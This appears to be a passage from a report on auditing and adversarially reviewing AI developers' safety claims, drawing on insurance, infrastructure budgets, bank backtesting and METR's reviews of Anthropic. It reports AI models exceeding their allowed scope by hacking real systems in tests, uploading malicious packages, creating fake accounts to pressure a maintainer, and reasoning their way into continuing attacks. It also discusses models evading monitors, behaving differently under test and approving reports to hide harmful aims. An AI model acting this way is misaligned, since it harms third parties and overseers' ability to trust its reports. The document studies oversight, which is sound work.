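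Allen recommends a government backstop for the largest losses, as the United States has for nuclear accidents and terrorism. This could persuade insurers to offer more cover. But they would have no reason to estimate the risk of losses the government had agreed to pay, so their prices would be least informative about the worst disasters. No price could be informative about the risk of human extinction, because no claim would ever be paid.

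## Retrospective audits

A retrospective audit checks a past claim against evidence that has emerged since. Unlike a scoring rule, it can be applied to any claim definite enough to be wrong. For example, an auditor could have checked Anthropic's list of people who could use its models without classifiers, even though nobody had bet on whether the list was accurate.

An audit's effect depends on what people do with the results. Researchers may simply publish the errors, as Bickel and Kim did with the Weather Channel's forecasts. Planners may use them to correct the next estimate, as British transport officials do, or regulators may penalize the claimant for them, as bank supervisors do. Publication alone works only if readers act on the results, and the army kept using its weather forecasts even after Arrow had tested them and found them worthless.

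### Turning past errors into a correction

Reference class forecasting, a procedure based on Kahneman and Tversky's outside view, corrects an estimate using the recorded errors of similar past cases. The forecaster collects finished projects of the same kind, calculates how far each exceeded its estimate, and ranks the overruns to find the allowance that would have covered a chosen share of the projects.

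Suppose ten past railways had cost overruns of −10, 5, 15, 25, 35, 45, 50, 60, 80 and 140 percent. Adding 40 percent to each estimate would have covered the costs of five of the ten, and adding 60 percent would have covered eight. A government that accepts an even chance of exceeding its budget would therefore add 40 percent to its next railway estimate, while one that accepts only a one-in-five chance would add 60 percent.

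In 2004 the British Department for Transport published uplifts calculated this way from completed transport projects. The last column shows them applied to a project that planners expect to cost £500 million.

| Type of project | Uplift for an even chance of overrun | Uplift for a one-in-five chance | Budget for a £500 million estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% | £575 million or £660 million |
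| Rail | 40% | 57% | £700 million or £785 million |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% | £615 million or £775 million |

These allowances are much larger than promoters tend to choose. Flyvbjerg (2005) reports in *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* that the owner of the Channel Tunnel told investors that 10 percent "would be a reasonable allowance" for unforeseen costs. Construction went 80 percent over budget, so even the 55 percent uplift would have been too small.

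The even-chance uplift is also too low for a government that builds many projects and cares about their total cost. In Flyvbjerg's sample, the average overrun for each type of project was higher than its even-chance uplift, because a few projects with very large overruns raised the average. Bridges overran by an average of 34 percent, so a government that added 23 percent to every bridge estimate would keep about half of its bridges within budget but overspend by about 9 percent overall.

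Past errors are a good guide only while estimators keep making them, so the records need updating. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* tells planners to base the optimism bias uplift on statistical modelling of similar projects. Consultants added more past cases to each class of project for the department's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*.

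The method seems to have worked in Britain. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) compared British projects, which used it, with American ones, which did not. The British projects beat their target probability of finishing within budget by 12 percent, while the American projects fell short of theirs by 17 percent. The two countries differ in more than their forecasting methods, so the uplifts may not explain the whole gap. If budgets that should hold half the time hold more often, either managers have become better at controlling costs or the uplifts are too large. A treasury used to overruns may welcome uplifts that are too large, but they tie up money it could have spent on something else.

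### What an average correction leaves out

Eliasson accepts that general uplifts can remove overruns on average, and cites Park's findings, but considers the average overrun the less serious problem. Swedish costs rose enormously for a minority of projects and only a little for most. Suppose a government approves ten projects estimated at 100 each, and nine cost 100 but the tenth costs 700. A uniform uplift of 60 percent raises the total budget to 1,600, which equals the total cost. But nine projects have 60 more than they need, the tenth is 540 short, and the government is still building a project it would have rejected at its true cost.

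Flyvbjerg disagrees with Eliasson about the causes of overruns but agrees that errors that vary widely between projects change which ones look best. Overruns in the 2005 paper varied this widely, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points for rail and 62 for bridges and tunnels.

Uplifts can still improve the choice between different types of project. The International Transport Forum (ITF, 2015) describes them as a way to compare projects more fairly. Suppose a railway and a road each have an estimated cost of 100, and the railway looks better because its expected benefits are 150 and the road's are 140. After the even-chance uplifts, the railway costs 140 and returns 1.07 for each unit spent, while the road costs 115 and returns 1.22.

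A generous budget can also change how people behave. Eliasson cites a study of Italian projects in which the authorities tended to overestimate how much money they needed, yet large overruns still occurred during construction. One possible explanation is that contractors took advantage of the large allowances.

Promoters who expect an uplift may also shade their estimates further. Subtracting a fixed amount from every claim did not change the claimant's incentive, but a percentage uplift strengthens the promoter's. If officials add 40 percent to every estimate, each £1 that a promoter removes lowers the budget by £1.40. The reward b therefore rises by 40 percent, and so does the promoter's best amount of shading, b/(2a).

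Suppose railways cost £700 million and promoters shade their estimates by £100 million, to £600 million. Officials notice the overruns and add an uplift of about 17 percent to later estimates. Promoters then shade by £117 million, so officials raise the uplift to 20 percent. The process settles with estimates of about £579 million and an uplift of 21 percent. But if promoters start by shading £200 million, it never settles. Their estimates fall from £500 million to £420 million and then £367 million, and the uplift is always too small.

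Park's results show no sign of such a spiral in Britain, where costs stayed within budget more often than planned. In the model, raising a, the penalty for a wrong estimate, can prevent a spiral by reducing the shading at every step.

### When a bank's losses exceed its limit

Bank regulators have such a penalty. A bank that uses its own model to decide how much capital it needs against trading losses has a reason to understate those losses, because capital is expensive. In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, introduced a check called backtesting.

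Each day, a bank estimates its value at risk, the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. It counts how many of the last 250 trading days, about a year, brought a loss larger than that day's estimate, and reports the count to its supervisor. An accurate model should produce two or three such days. The bank's capital requirement is roughly its recent average value at risk, scaled up to cover ten days of trading, times a multiplier that rises with the count.

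| Days with a loss above the limit | Zone | Multiplier | Chance that an accurate model does this badly or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | – |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 10.8% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 4.1% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.4% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 0.4% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 0.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | Under 0.1% |

The committee's later rules use a different measure of risk and multipliers from 1.5 to 2, but keep the count and the zones.

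The yellow zone exists because a year of trading cannot reliably distinguish accurate models from inaccurate ones. A bank with an accurate model has about an 11 percent chance of leaving the green zone through bad luck. A bank whose losses exceed its limit on 2 percent of days, twice as often as they should, has a 44 percent chance of staying in the green zone. Supervisors can therefore waive the higher multiplier in the yellow zone if the bank shows that its model was not at fault.

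The multiplier alone would not deter a large understatement. Suppose, ignoring the scaling for ten days, that an honest bank reports a value at risk of $10 million and holds three times that, or $30 million. If it reports $7 million instead, and its daily results follow a bell curve, its losses will exceed the reported figure on about 13 days a year, which puts it in the red zone. Its multiplier then rises to four, but it still holds only $28 million. Any understatement of more than a quarter saves capital, because the multiplier can rise by only a third. The committee therefore relies on another threat. In the red zone, supervisors presume that the model is wrong, make the bank improve it and can stop the bank from using it.

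Several banks responded to this system by overstating their risk. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?*, examined 7,354 trading days at Canada's six largest commercial banks. Losses should have exceeded the limit on about 74 of those days but did so on only two. The researchers estimated that the banks had overstated their risk by 19 to 79 percent. They attributed this to extreme caution and to adding up the risks of different departments as if all would lose money on the same day.

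The rule may have encouraged the caution by penalizing errors in only one direction. A bank with too many large losses faces a higher multiplier and an investigation, but a bank with none faces neither, even though that also suggests a poor model. Overstating risk does raise the capital requirement, but this matters little to a bank that already holds more capital than it needs.

It matters a great deal to a bank that is short of capital. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, found that when a bank's equity fell, its losses exceeded its reported limits substantially more often in the next quarter. The underreporting was especially common when the whole financial system was under strain. O'Brien and Szerszeń, in *An Evaluation of Bank Measures for Market Risk Before, During and After the Financial Crisis*, found that large American banks' risk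 figures were very cautious before the crisis, but that during it the banks had too many large losses, close together. Part of that change was probably honest, since models that rely on past prices adjust slowly to a crash. Still, years of overstating risk did not make the banks' figures reliable when the risk was greatest.

AI developers publish too few risk ratings for anyone to count errors in this way, but an auditor could count the failures of a safeguard. Suppose a company claims that its classifier misses at most one harmful request in a hundred, and an auditor sends the classifier 250 disguised test messages a year. If the messages are varied enough that the classifier's misses are independent, the percentages in the table apply unchanged. After five misses, the company could have to add other protections until the next count. The auditor should also count how many harmless messages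 the classifier blocks, because otherwise the company could pass the test by blocking almost everything.

### Searching old transcripts

The largest audits of AI models' past behaviour have so far led mainly to published reports. In one, Anthropic began searching on 23 July 2026 for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff had found the first three incidents by 24 July, in six of the 141,006 test runs they reviewed.

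That is one run in about 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 of the transcripts at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of finding any of the six. Complaints from victims would not have helped either, because neither of the two affected organisations Anthropic had contacted by then had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic did not notice the transcripts this search had missed until August, when it was assembling material for METR. They included the fourth incident, which dated from January; the earliest of the first three was from April. The wider search covered 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as the first, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. Claude reviewed only those with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

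The search found all four known incidents, which is a useful check on it. A search that detects only half of such cases would find all four about 6 percent of the time. But all four came from tests built by one partner, and Anthropic already knew what they looked like, so the search could be worse at finding other kinds of misbehaviour. Using Claude to read Claude's transcripts may be another weakness. When Anthropic tried out new monitors that read a model's reasoning, the monitors missed the most worrying incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that the model was in a simulation. The wide search did find that incident.

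The result also depends on how severe a case has to be before the company reports it. In September, Anthropic ruled out only cases of similar or worse severity. In October, it reported milder ones, in which Claude worked around restrictions on real websites. Milder cases still help anyone estimate risk from near misses, so a company should report how many cases its search found at each level of severity.

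A search of one company's records can't cover tests that someone else ran. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models and found 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

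The 122 runs therefore included more affected runs than the 141,006 that Anthropic first searched. The rates are not directly comparable, because AISI had deliberately switched on internet access. But the comparison shows that searching more transcripts helps only if the extra ones include situations where models misbehave. AISI has since reviewed about 40,000 of its own past transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

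### A second look at the July incidents

After further work, Anthropic changed both its count of the incidents and its explanation of them. In July, it considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. It was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped when it identified its target as real.

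For the September assessment, researchers restarted the models partway through the transcripts, sometimes after changing the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious software package to a public site, and 15 real systems had installed it. When researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The newest model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most of the reruns. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The company says it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's account of what it believed.

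The July post was too favourable to the company in three ways. It reported too few incidents, attributed too much to the test set-up and claimed more improvement in the newest model than the evidence supported. Anthropic attributes the mistakes to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. Because they all came from one hurried analysis, they are weak evidence of a general bias. Other results also partly support the hope that newer models would improve. In a simulated version of a similar test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two later models.

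The fourth incident came to light while Anthropic was preparing transcripts for METR, so involving outsiders improved this audit before they had examined anything. METR's agreement with Anthropic initially ran for eight weeks and gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It also gave METR access to employees, whom Anthropic allowed to share confidential information.

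An investigator also needs some control over what it publishes. When METR reviewed the automated research section of the August risk report, Anthropic could remove confidential information from the published review, but METR could disclose any removals and whether any finding depended heavily on the removed material.

AISI (2026) and Anthropic each investigated the British incident. On 23 October, they published separate analyses of why Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Each organisation might prefer to blame the other's work, since AISI had designed the test and left the internet connected, and Anthropic had trained the model. A finding that both accept is therefore more convincing than one from either alone.

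### What state laws will add

Until recently, developers decided for themselves whether to look for past failures and whether to publish them, but American states have begun to limit some of that choice. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report such incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers,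 beginning in 2028.

None of these duties requires anyone to compare an old risk rating with later evidence. Incident reports can supply some of that evidence, but they cover only incidents that meet the legal definition. California's definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe that has already begun. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's four incidents would probably not have qualified, because they injured nobody and Claude never tried to hide what it was doing.

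California comes closest to judging past claims with its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A court enforcing the ban would have to compare a company's statement with the facts. But the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a court could punish a company that lied about its safeguards, but probably not one that sincerely overlooked a group of users the safeguards didn't cover.

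The value of the Illinois audits will depend on what the auditors check. The annual audits of rating agencies checked only whether the agencies followed their own methods. If the Illinois auditors likewise check only whether a developer followed its published framework, a developer with a poor framework could pass every year.

An auditor could also check a random sample of the developer's earlier safety claims against later evidence. Incident reports filed in California would be an obvious place to start, since developers will have filed two years of them by 2028. But California publishes only anonymised totals from those reports, so an Illinois auditor would probably have to ask the developer for the originals.

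## Adversarial review

In adversarial review, a reviewer is assigned to find where a claim fails. Unlike a retrospective audit, this doesn't have to wait for new evidence, so the reviewer can challenge a claim before anyone acts on it. How hard reviewers look depends on what they gain or lose by finding a fault, and an experiment with pollution auditors in India shows how much that can matter.

### Who pays the auditor

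Industrial plants in the state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. An auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client. In the model of a claimant with two rewards, the auditor's b was the next contract.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed these incentives for some plants over two years and left the old system in place for the others. *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary from the economists' research network, J-PAL, gives the sample as 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to plants in the treatment group, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

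Auditors under the old system reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements put the true share at 59 percent. So out of every 100 plants, 93 got a clean report, and at least 52 of those reports were wrong. A clean report should have lowered a reader's estimate of the chance of a violation only from 59 percent to about 56 percent.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. The plants also cut their pollution, perhaps because doing so had become cheaper than persuading an auditor to lie. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that Gujarat's regulator issued guidelines in 2015 requiring random assignment of auditors.

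The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. Those measurements were possible because an engineer can go back to the same chimney. Nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe that way, but a second evaluator can repeat a test of an AI model's abilities or check who has access to the model.

### A second estimate

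Since 2000, Norway has had outside consultants, under contract to the Ministry of Finance, check the cost estimates of large state projects before Parliament votes on the money. The consultants calculate their own range of likely costs, and Parliament normally sets a budget with about an 85 percent chance of being enough. The agency in charge gets a lower target, which it has about an even chance of meeting.

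Overruns fell, but larger budgets would reduce them even if the estimates were no better. Suppose a road is equally likely to cost anything from 80 to 120. It will exceed a budget of 100 half the time, but a budget of 114 only 15 percent of the time.

The consultants' own figures are more useful for detecting bias. If an agency's estimates are lower than the consultants' on average across all the projects they check, the agency is probably biased towards low costs. A reviewer who only comments on an estimate doesn't produce a second figure to compare it with. Most outside reviews of AI safety claims have been comments of this kind.

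### Agreeing with the rating but not the argument

METR reviewed five of Anthropic's risk assessments between October 2025 and November 2026. It agreed with the company's overall rating every time but was often unconvinced by the argument for that rating.

| Review | Agreed with the overall rating? | Accepted the argument? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Yes | Mostly |
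| March 2026: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | Partly, with several weak subclaims |
| May 2026: automated research | Yes, because of later evidence | No |
| October 2026: misalignment | Yes, as a best guess | No |
| November 2026: automated research | Yes | Not on whether models had crossed the early warning threshold |

In the first review, METR divided Anthropic's case into 16 claims. For most, it judged separately whether the reasoning was sound, whether Anthropic had supplied enough information and whether METR believed the claim. It agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two, but found significant problems in the reasoning or information behind five. Its main doubt was whether Anthropic's tests would reveal a model hiding its aims. It still thought the risk was low, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable.

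METR raised a similar doubt in March. It suspected that Opus 4.6 might behave better when it recognised a test, and pointed to minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. Other misbehaviour of this kind could also have gone unnoticed.

The May review was the most critical of the first three. Anthropic had based its "very low" rating for automated research partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR thought the survey was too small, its questions too coarse and its framing poor. It added that METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative, which made the model look less capable.

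One answer can change the result of a small survey. Suppose ten people are asked whether a model could replace a researcher, and nine say no while the tenth doesn't reply. Counting the missing answer as a no makes the result unanimous. If the tenth person would have said yes, the survey would suggest that about a tenth of the staff think it could. Even a unanimous result proves little, because if a quarter of all staff would say yes, ten people chosen at random would all say no about 6 percent of the time.

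METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had seen only the report. It agreed because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own test results and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

By October, reviewers' agreement with Anthropic's conclusion depended even less on the company's argument for it. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was also that the risk from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

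These reviews therefore support Anthropic less than five agreements in a row would suggest. METR often reached the same rating through different reasoning, which depends on the models being unable to do much harm. If a future model is much more capable, that reasoning might no longer hold, leaving only the arguments METR found inadequate.

### What reviewers corrected

The October 2025 review also uncovered a factual error before publication. METR had sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including some about how the company had trained its models' written reasoning. Training can teach a model to make that reasoning look harmless, which makes it less useful to anyone checking for bad intentions. Anthropic first replied that training pressure of this kind had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible,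 and revised parts of its report.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version listed nine minor and three significant ones. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems between the two versions. The fixes improved Anthropic's report, but they also meant that readers saw a better argument than the one Anthropic had first considered good enough to send for review.

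In 2026, after the March and May reviews led to changes, METR instead published separate reviews of the original and updated versions and advised readers to use the review of the original. This is a better way to study bias because it keeps a record of the mistakes the company made on its own. Reviewing only the corrected text can make a company look more careful than it was.

Both the mistaken answer about training and the missing survey reply favoured Anthropic. Two errors are too few to show a pattern, since two honest mistakes would both favour the company by chance one time in four. METR was also checking an argument that the risk was low, so it had more reason to look for overconfidence than for needless alarm. A fairer test would include a second reviewer who looked for places where the company had overstated the danger.

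### The public and private versions

Comparing Anthropic's public and private estimates is more revealing, because it shows what the company believed when it published. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." A doubled pace of progress was one of the company's thresholds for automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less definite in the private version. There, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

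METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The figure fits METR's view that the July models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

Anthropic's public statement matched its best guess but left out its uncertainty, whereas a cost estimator who writes down 100 and tells the government 80 misreports the best guess itself. If Anthropic's staff thought there was a 40 percent chance that the true figure was above two, "not yet" would more likely be right than wrong, but someone who read it as near certainty would badly underestimate the chance that the company had crossed the threshold. Anthropic may have removed the qualification to hide its pace from competitors, but the effect on readers would be the same.

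METR also made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, much as the Norwegian consultants do for a road's cost. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

Part of the estimate came from an index that combines many benchmark scores. In METR's main analysis, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and uncertainty in the scores gave a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. The index therefore can't show whether Anthropic had passed a factor of two. The team also relied on evidence that METR could not publish.

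METR might have a financial reason to find rapid acceleration. In August, it announced on its *Updates* page that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, partly to track AI systems that improve themselves. Donors may consider that work more urgent if such improvement has begun. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found it only because they were looking for it.

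In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) went further than the team, concluding from the public report that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the confidential version. Her conclusion is useful for seeing how an informed reader interprets the published evidence, but it doesn't independently confirm METR's conclusion.

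### Terms of access

METR's agreements with AI companies have become less restrictive. Its early trials with OpenAI and Anthropic were confidential, and it had no right to share its findings outside the companies. Its later reviews differ in what METR could see and in how much the company could change.

| Review | What METR used | What the company could do to the text | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
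| October 2025 | Unredacted drafts, written answers, calls with staff and one separate employee interview | Review it before publication under a confidentiality agreement | Made no changes |
| October 2026 | Only Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto it or remove any part | Removed nothing, but suggested minor changes |
| November 2026 | The private report, internal data and staff interviews | Remove non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had done so | Removed most of the key evidence from METR's acceleration assessment |

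In October 2026 Anthropic could have stopped publication altogether, but it let METR publish everything. In November METR had more freedom to describe what was missing but published much less of what it knew, probably because it had seen far more. A reviewer who studies how a company trains its models will learn many secrets that competitors would like to know, while one who reads only a risk report will learn few. Better access can therefore make a reviewer's verdict more reliable but harder for anyone else to check.

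METR wrote in November that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal." Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. If he is right, publishing them could increase the danger the review was supposed to measure. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but preferred a redacted report to none, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version.

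One arrangement from the October 2025 review could help. Anthropic asked METR to comment on whether the cuts to Anthropic's own report were justified, whether they struck a fair balance with the public's interest, and whether they affected any disagreement between the two. METR thought the cuts were reasonable and confirmed that Anthropic had marked every one in the text. Anthropic also added a summary of one important cut when METR asked for it.

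Another outside body could do the same for METR's work. It would read the full evidence and publish only whether the public summary was fair. Cotra prefers to publish as much of the evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can judge the evaluators as well as the companies.

### Choosing reviewers and blocking reviews

AI companies can mostly still choose their reviewers, as Gujarat's plants could choose their auditors. This can produce a bias even when the reviewers are honest. Suppose five reviewers are equally competent and their verdicts on a model's risk vary randomly around the truth. A company that could predict their verdicts and chose the most lenient reviewer would get a verdict about 1.16 standard deviations too favourable on average. Assigning reviewers at random would remove this bias, but it requires a pool of qualified reviewers, and few organisations can do this work.

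A favourable review is evidence that a risk report is sound even if the company could have vetoed an unfavourable one, provided the reviewer didn't soften the verdict to avoid a veto. Suppose 30 percent of risk reports contain a serious flaw, and a reviewer detects such a flaw 60 percent of the time and never objects to a sound report. A favourable review then lowers the chance of a flaw from 30 percent to about 15 percent.

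But if the company quietly commissions up to three independent reviews and publishes only a favourable one, a flawed report has a 78 percent chance of getting at least one favourable review. The published review then lowers the chance of a flaw only to about 25 percent. Companies could prevent this by announcing each review before it starts, so that readers would notice if one never appeared.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* suggests another way to reduce a company's control over its review. It assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same month. METR found that the redacted information was not important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. When several companies take part in one exercise, a company that refuses access or insists on heavy redactions stands out, though companies still have to volunteer.

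### Assessors inside the company

In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says it can't make all the relevant information public, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help people do harm, so it wants evaluators to see the information and publish their evidence and reasoning. Its stated aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

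The acceleration assessment shows what inside access can add. From 12 August to 29 October, METR received test scores for unreleased models, figures from training and interviews with researchers. It also learned when particular models had become available to most employees. Someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz writes that including the internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and that the single jump no longer explained the data.

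Talking to staff also stopped METR from taking one figure at face value. In informal polls, employees said the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since a researcher who prepares an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and the experiment may fail. METR estimated that the company's progress was about 2 times faster.

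A sceptic might reply that METR can't really check Anthropic, because Anthropic supplies the evidence. Even in the later, deeper assessment, the company could decline requests for information. METR did not ask for or receive permission to use the unreleased models itself. In the 2025 review, METR could not verify the company's estimates of how much computing power had gone into its models. METR staff acknowledged at the time that their methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review.

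This objection is strongest if a company sets out to deceive. Most of the errors described so far could have been honest, and a reviewer can find honest errors in evidence the company supplies. Anthropic found its mistake about training pressure only because METR asked a further question. An embedded reviewer can also compare training logs, internal messages and separate accounts from staff, which a dishonest company would struggle to keep consistent.

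METR tried a simple version of this in 2025. It asked to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's official answers, to check whether their accounts matched. Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal chat system and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR completed only one interview before publishing, and found no substantial inconsistency. If one in five employees would recognise a company's answer as false, interviewing one employee at random has an 80 percent chance of missing the problem, while interviewing ten has an 11 percent chance. Volunteers may be less likely than randomly chosen employees to know about a problem, or less willing to mention it.

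Embedded reviewers can also become too friendly with the people they are reviewing, or avoid a harsh verdict because they want to be invited back. Under Anthropic's criteria, which partly address this, evaluators should have expertise in how tests can go wrong and should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Anthropic has begun working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Readers can judge whether a consulting firm meets those criteria only if the firm discloses its other business with the developer.

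METR, a nonprofit, has $71 million in new commitments, which make it much less vulnerable than Gujarat's auditors to losing a client's fee. Losing access could still hurt METR, because it could say little about a company's unreleased models without that company's cooperation. A legal right of access would protect an unwelcome reviewer better than any promise from the company. Until such a right exists, a company could at least commit to a fixed term and publish its reasons if it ended the agreement early.

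### Trying to break the claim

Adversarial review can mean reading an argument for weak points, but a stronger form is to attack the safeguard the argument relies on. METR's updates describe two such exercises in 2026, each lasting three weeks. In March, a METR employee tested part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. In October, employees of METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. The testers found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in each exercise.

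A successful attack gives the company something definite to fix, and nobody has to agree on what "very low" means to see that a safeguard failed. But it doesn't show how often the failure would matter in practice. An unsuccessful attack is harder to interpret because the attackers may not have been good enough. One solution is to plant several weaknesses without telling the attackers. Their failure to find anything else is reassuring if they find nine out of ten planted weaknesses, but means very little if they find only two.

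Reviewers can also look for counterexamples to a safety case. In 2026 six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on a case in which Google DeepMind argued that its models were incapable of scheming, or secretly working against their developers. An argument from inability usually has two steps. First, a model would need certain abilities to cause serious harm by scheming. Second, tests show that it lacks them. A reviewer can attack the first step by describing a harmful plan that doesn't require those abilities, and the second by showing that a model could have an ability and still fail the test.

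Either counterexample would break the argument without showing that any model is dangerous. If a test requires a model to solve a puzzle in one attempt, and the model succeeds on the fifth, the developer can no longer use that test to rule out the ability, though the model may still be harmless for other reasons. As with METR's reviews, readers need to know whether the reviewer rejected the conclusion or only the argument for it.

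Spending four person-months reviewing one argument would cost $100,000, at $25,000 per person-month. That is little compared with the cost of decisions that may depend on the review. In the earlier example, delaying a new model's release for a month cost $560 million, more than 5,000 times as much. The shortage of qualified people and the time they need are therefore greater obstacles than their pay. A review that takes four months is of little use for a decision due in four weeks, unless the developer shares drafts much earlier.

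### Claude as a critic

A model can review an argument in minutes, and Anthropic has already tried using one. Its August 2026 report has a section titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment", which presents Claude's assessment of the argument about misalignment, so Claude was helping to judge whether models like itself could be trusted.

Claude's approval of the argument is very weak evidence about whether Claude is misaligned. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a model has harmful aims and would always approve a reassuring report to protect them, and that a model without such aims approves the report 80 percent of the time. If the model approves, the chance that it has harmful aims rises slightly, to about 6 percent. An objection is more useful, because people can check whether it is correct without trusting the model that raised it.

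Even a well-intentioned model may share its developer's blind spots, because the developer chose how to train it and may have rewarded it for agreeing with people. A rival company's model would be a useful second critic, although a developer would not want to give it the confidential parts of the report.

Any capable model could easily find some of the faults. It could compare the survey replies with the published summary and notice that one reply was missing, or point out that the private estimate was less certain than the public one. But it could not have discovered from the February report alone that contractors were using models without the biological classifiers, because Anthropic had left the contractors out of the report. To find such an omission, the model would need access to records of who was using the company's systems.

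Anthropic could measure how good a critic Claude is before relying on it. Staff could take old risk reports, insert 20 realistic errors into each and ask Claude to find them. Half the errors should understate the risk and half should overstate it. If Claude found nine of the ten overstatements but only four of the ten understatements, it would be biased in its developer's favour. Staff should also count its false objections, since a critic that objected to every sentence would find all 20 errors without being useful. Outsiders should write the errors and keep them secret, so that nobody can train the model to find them.
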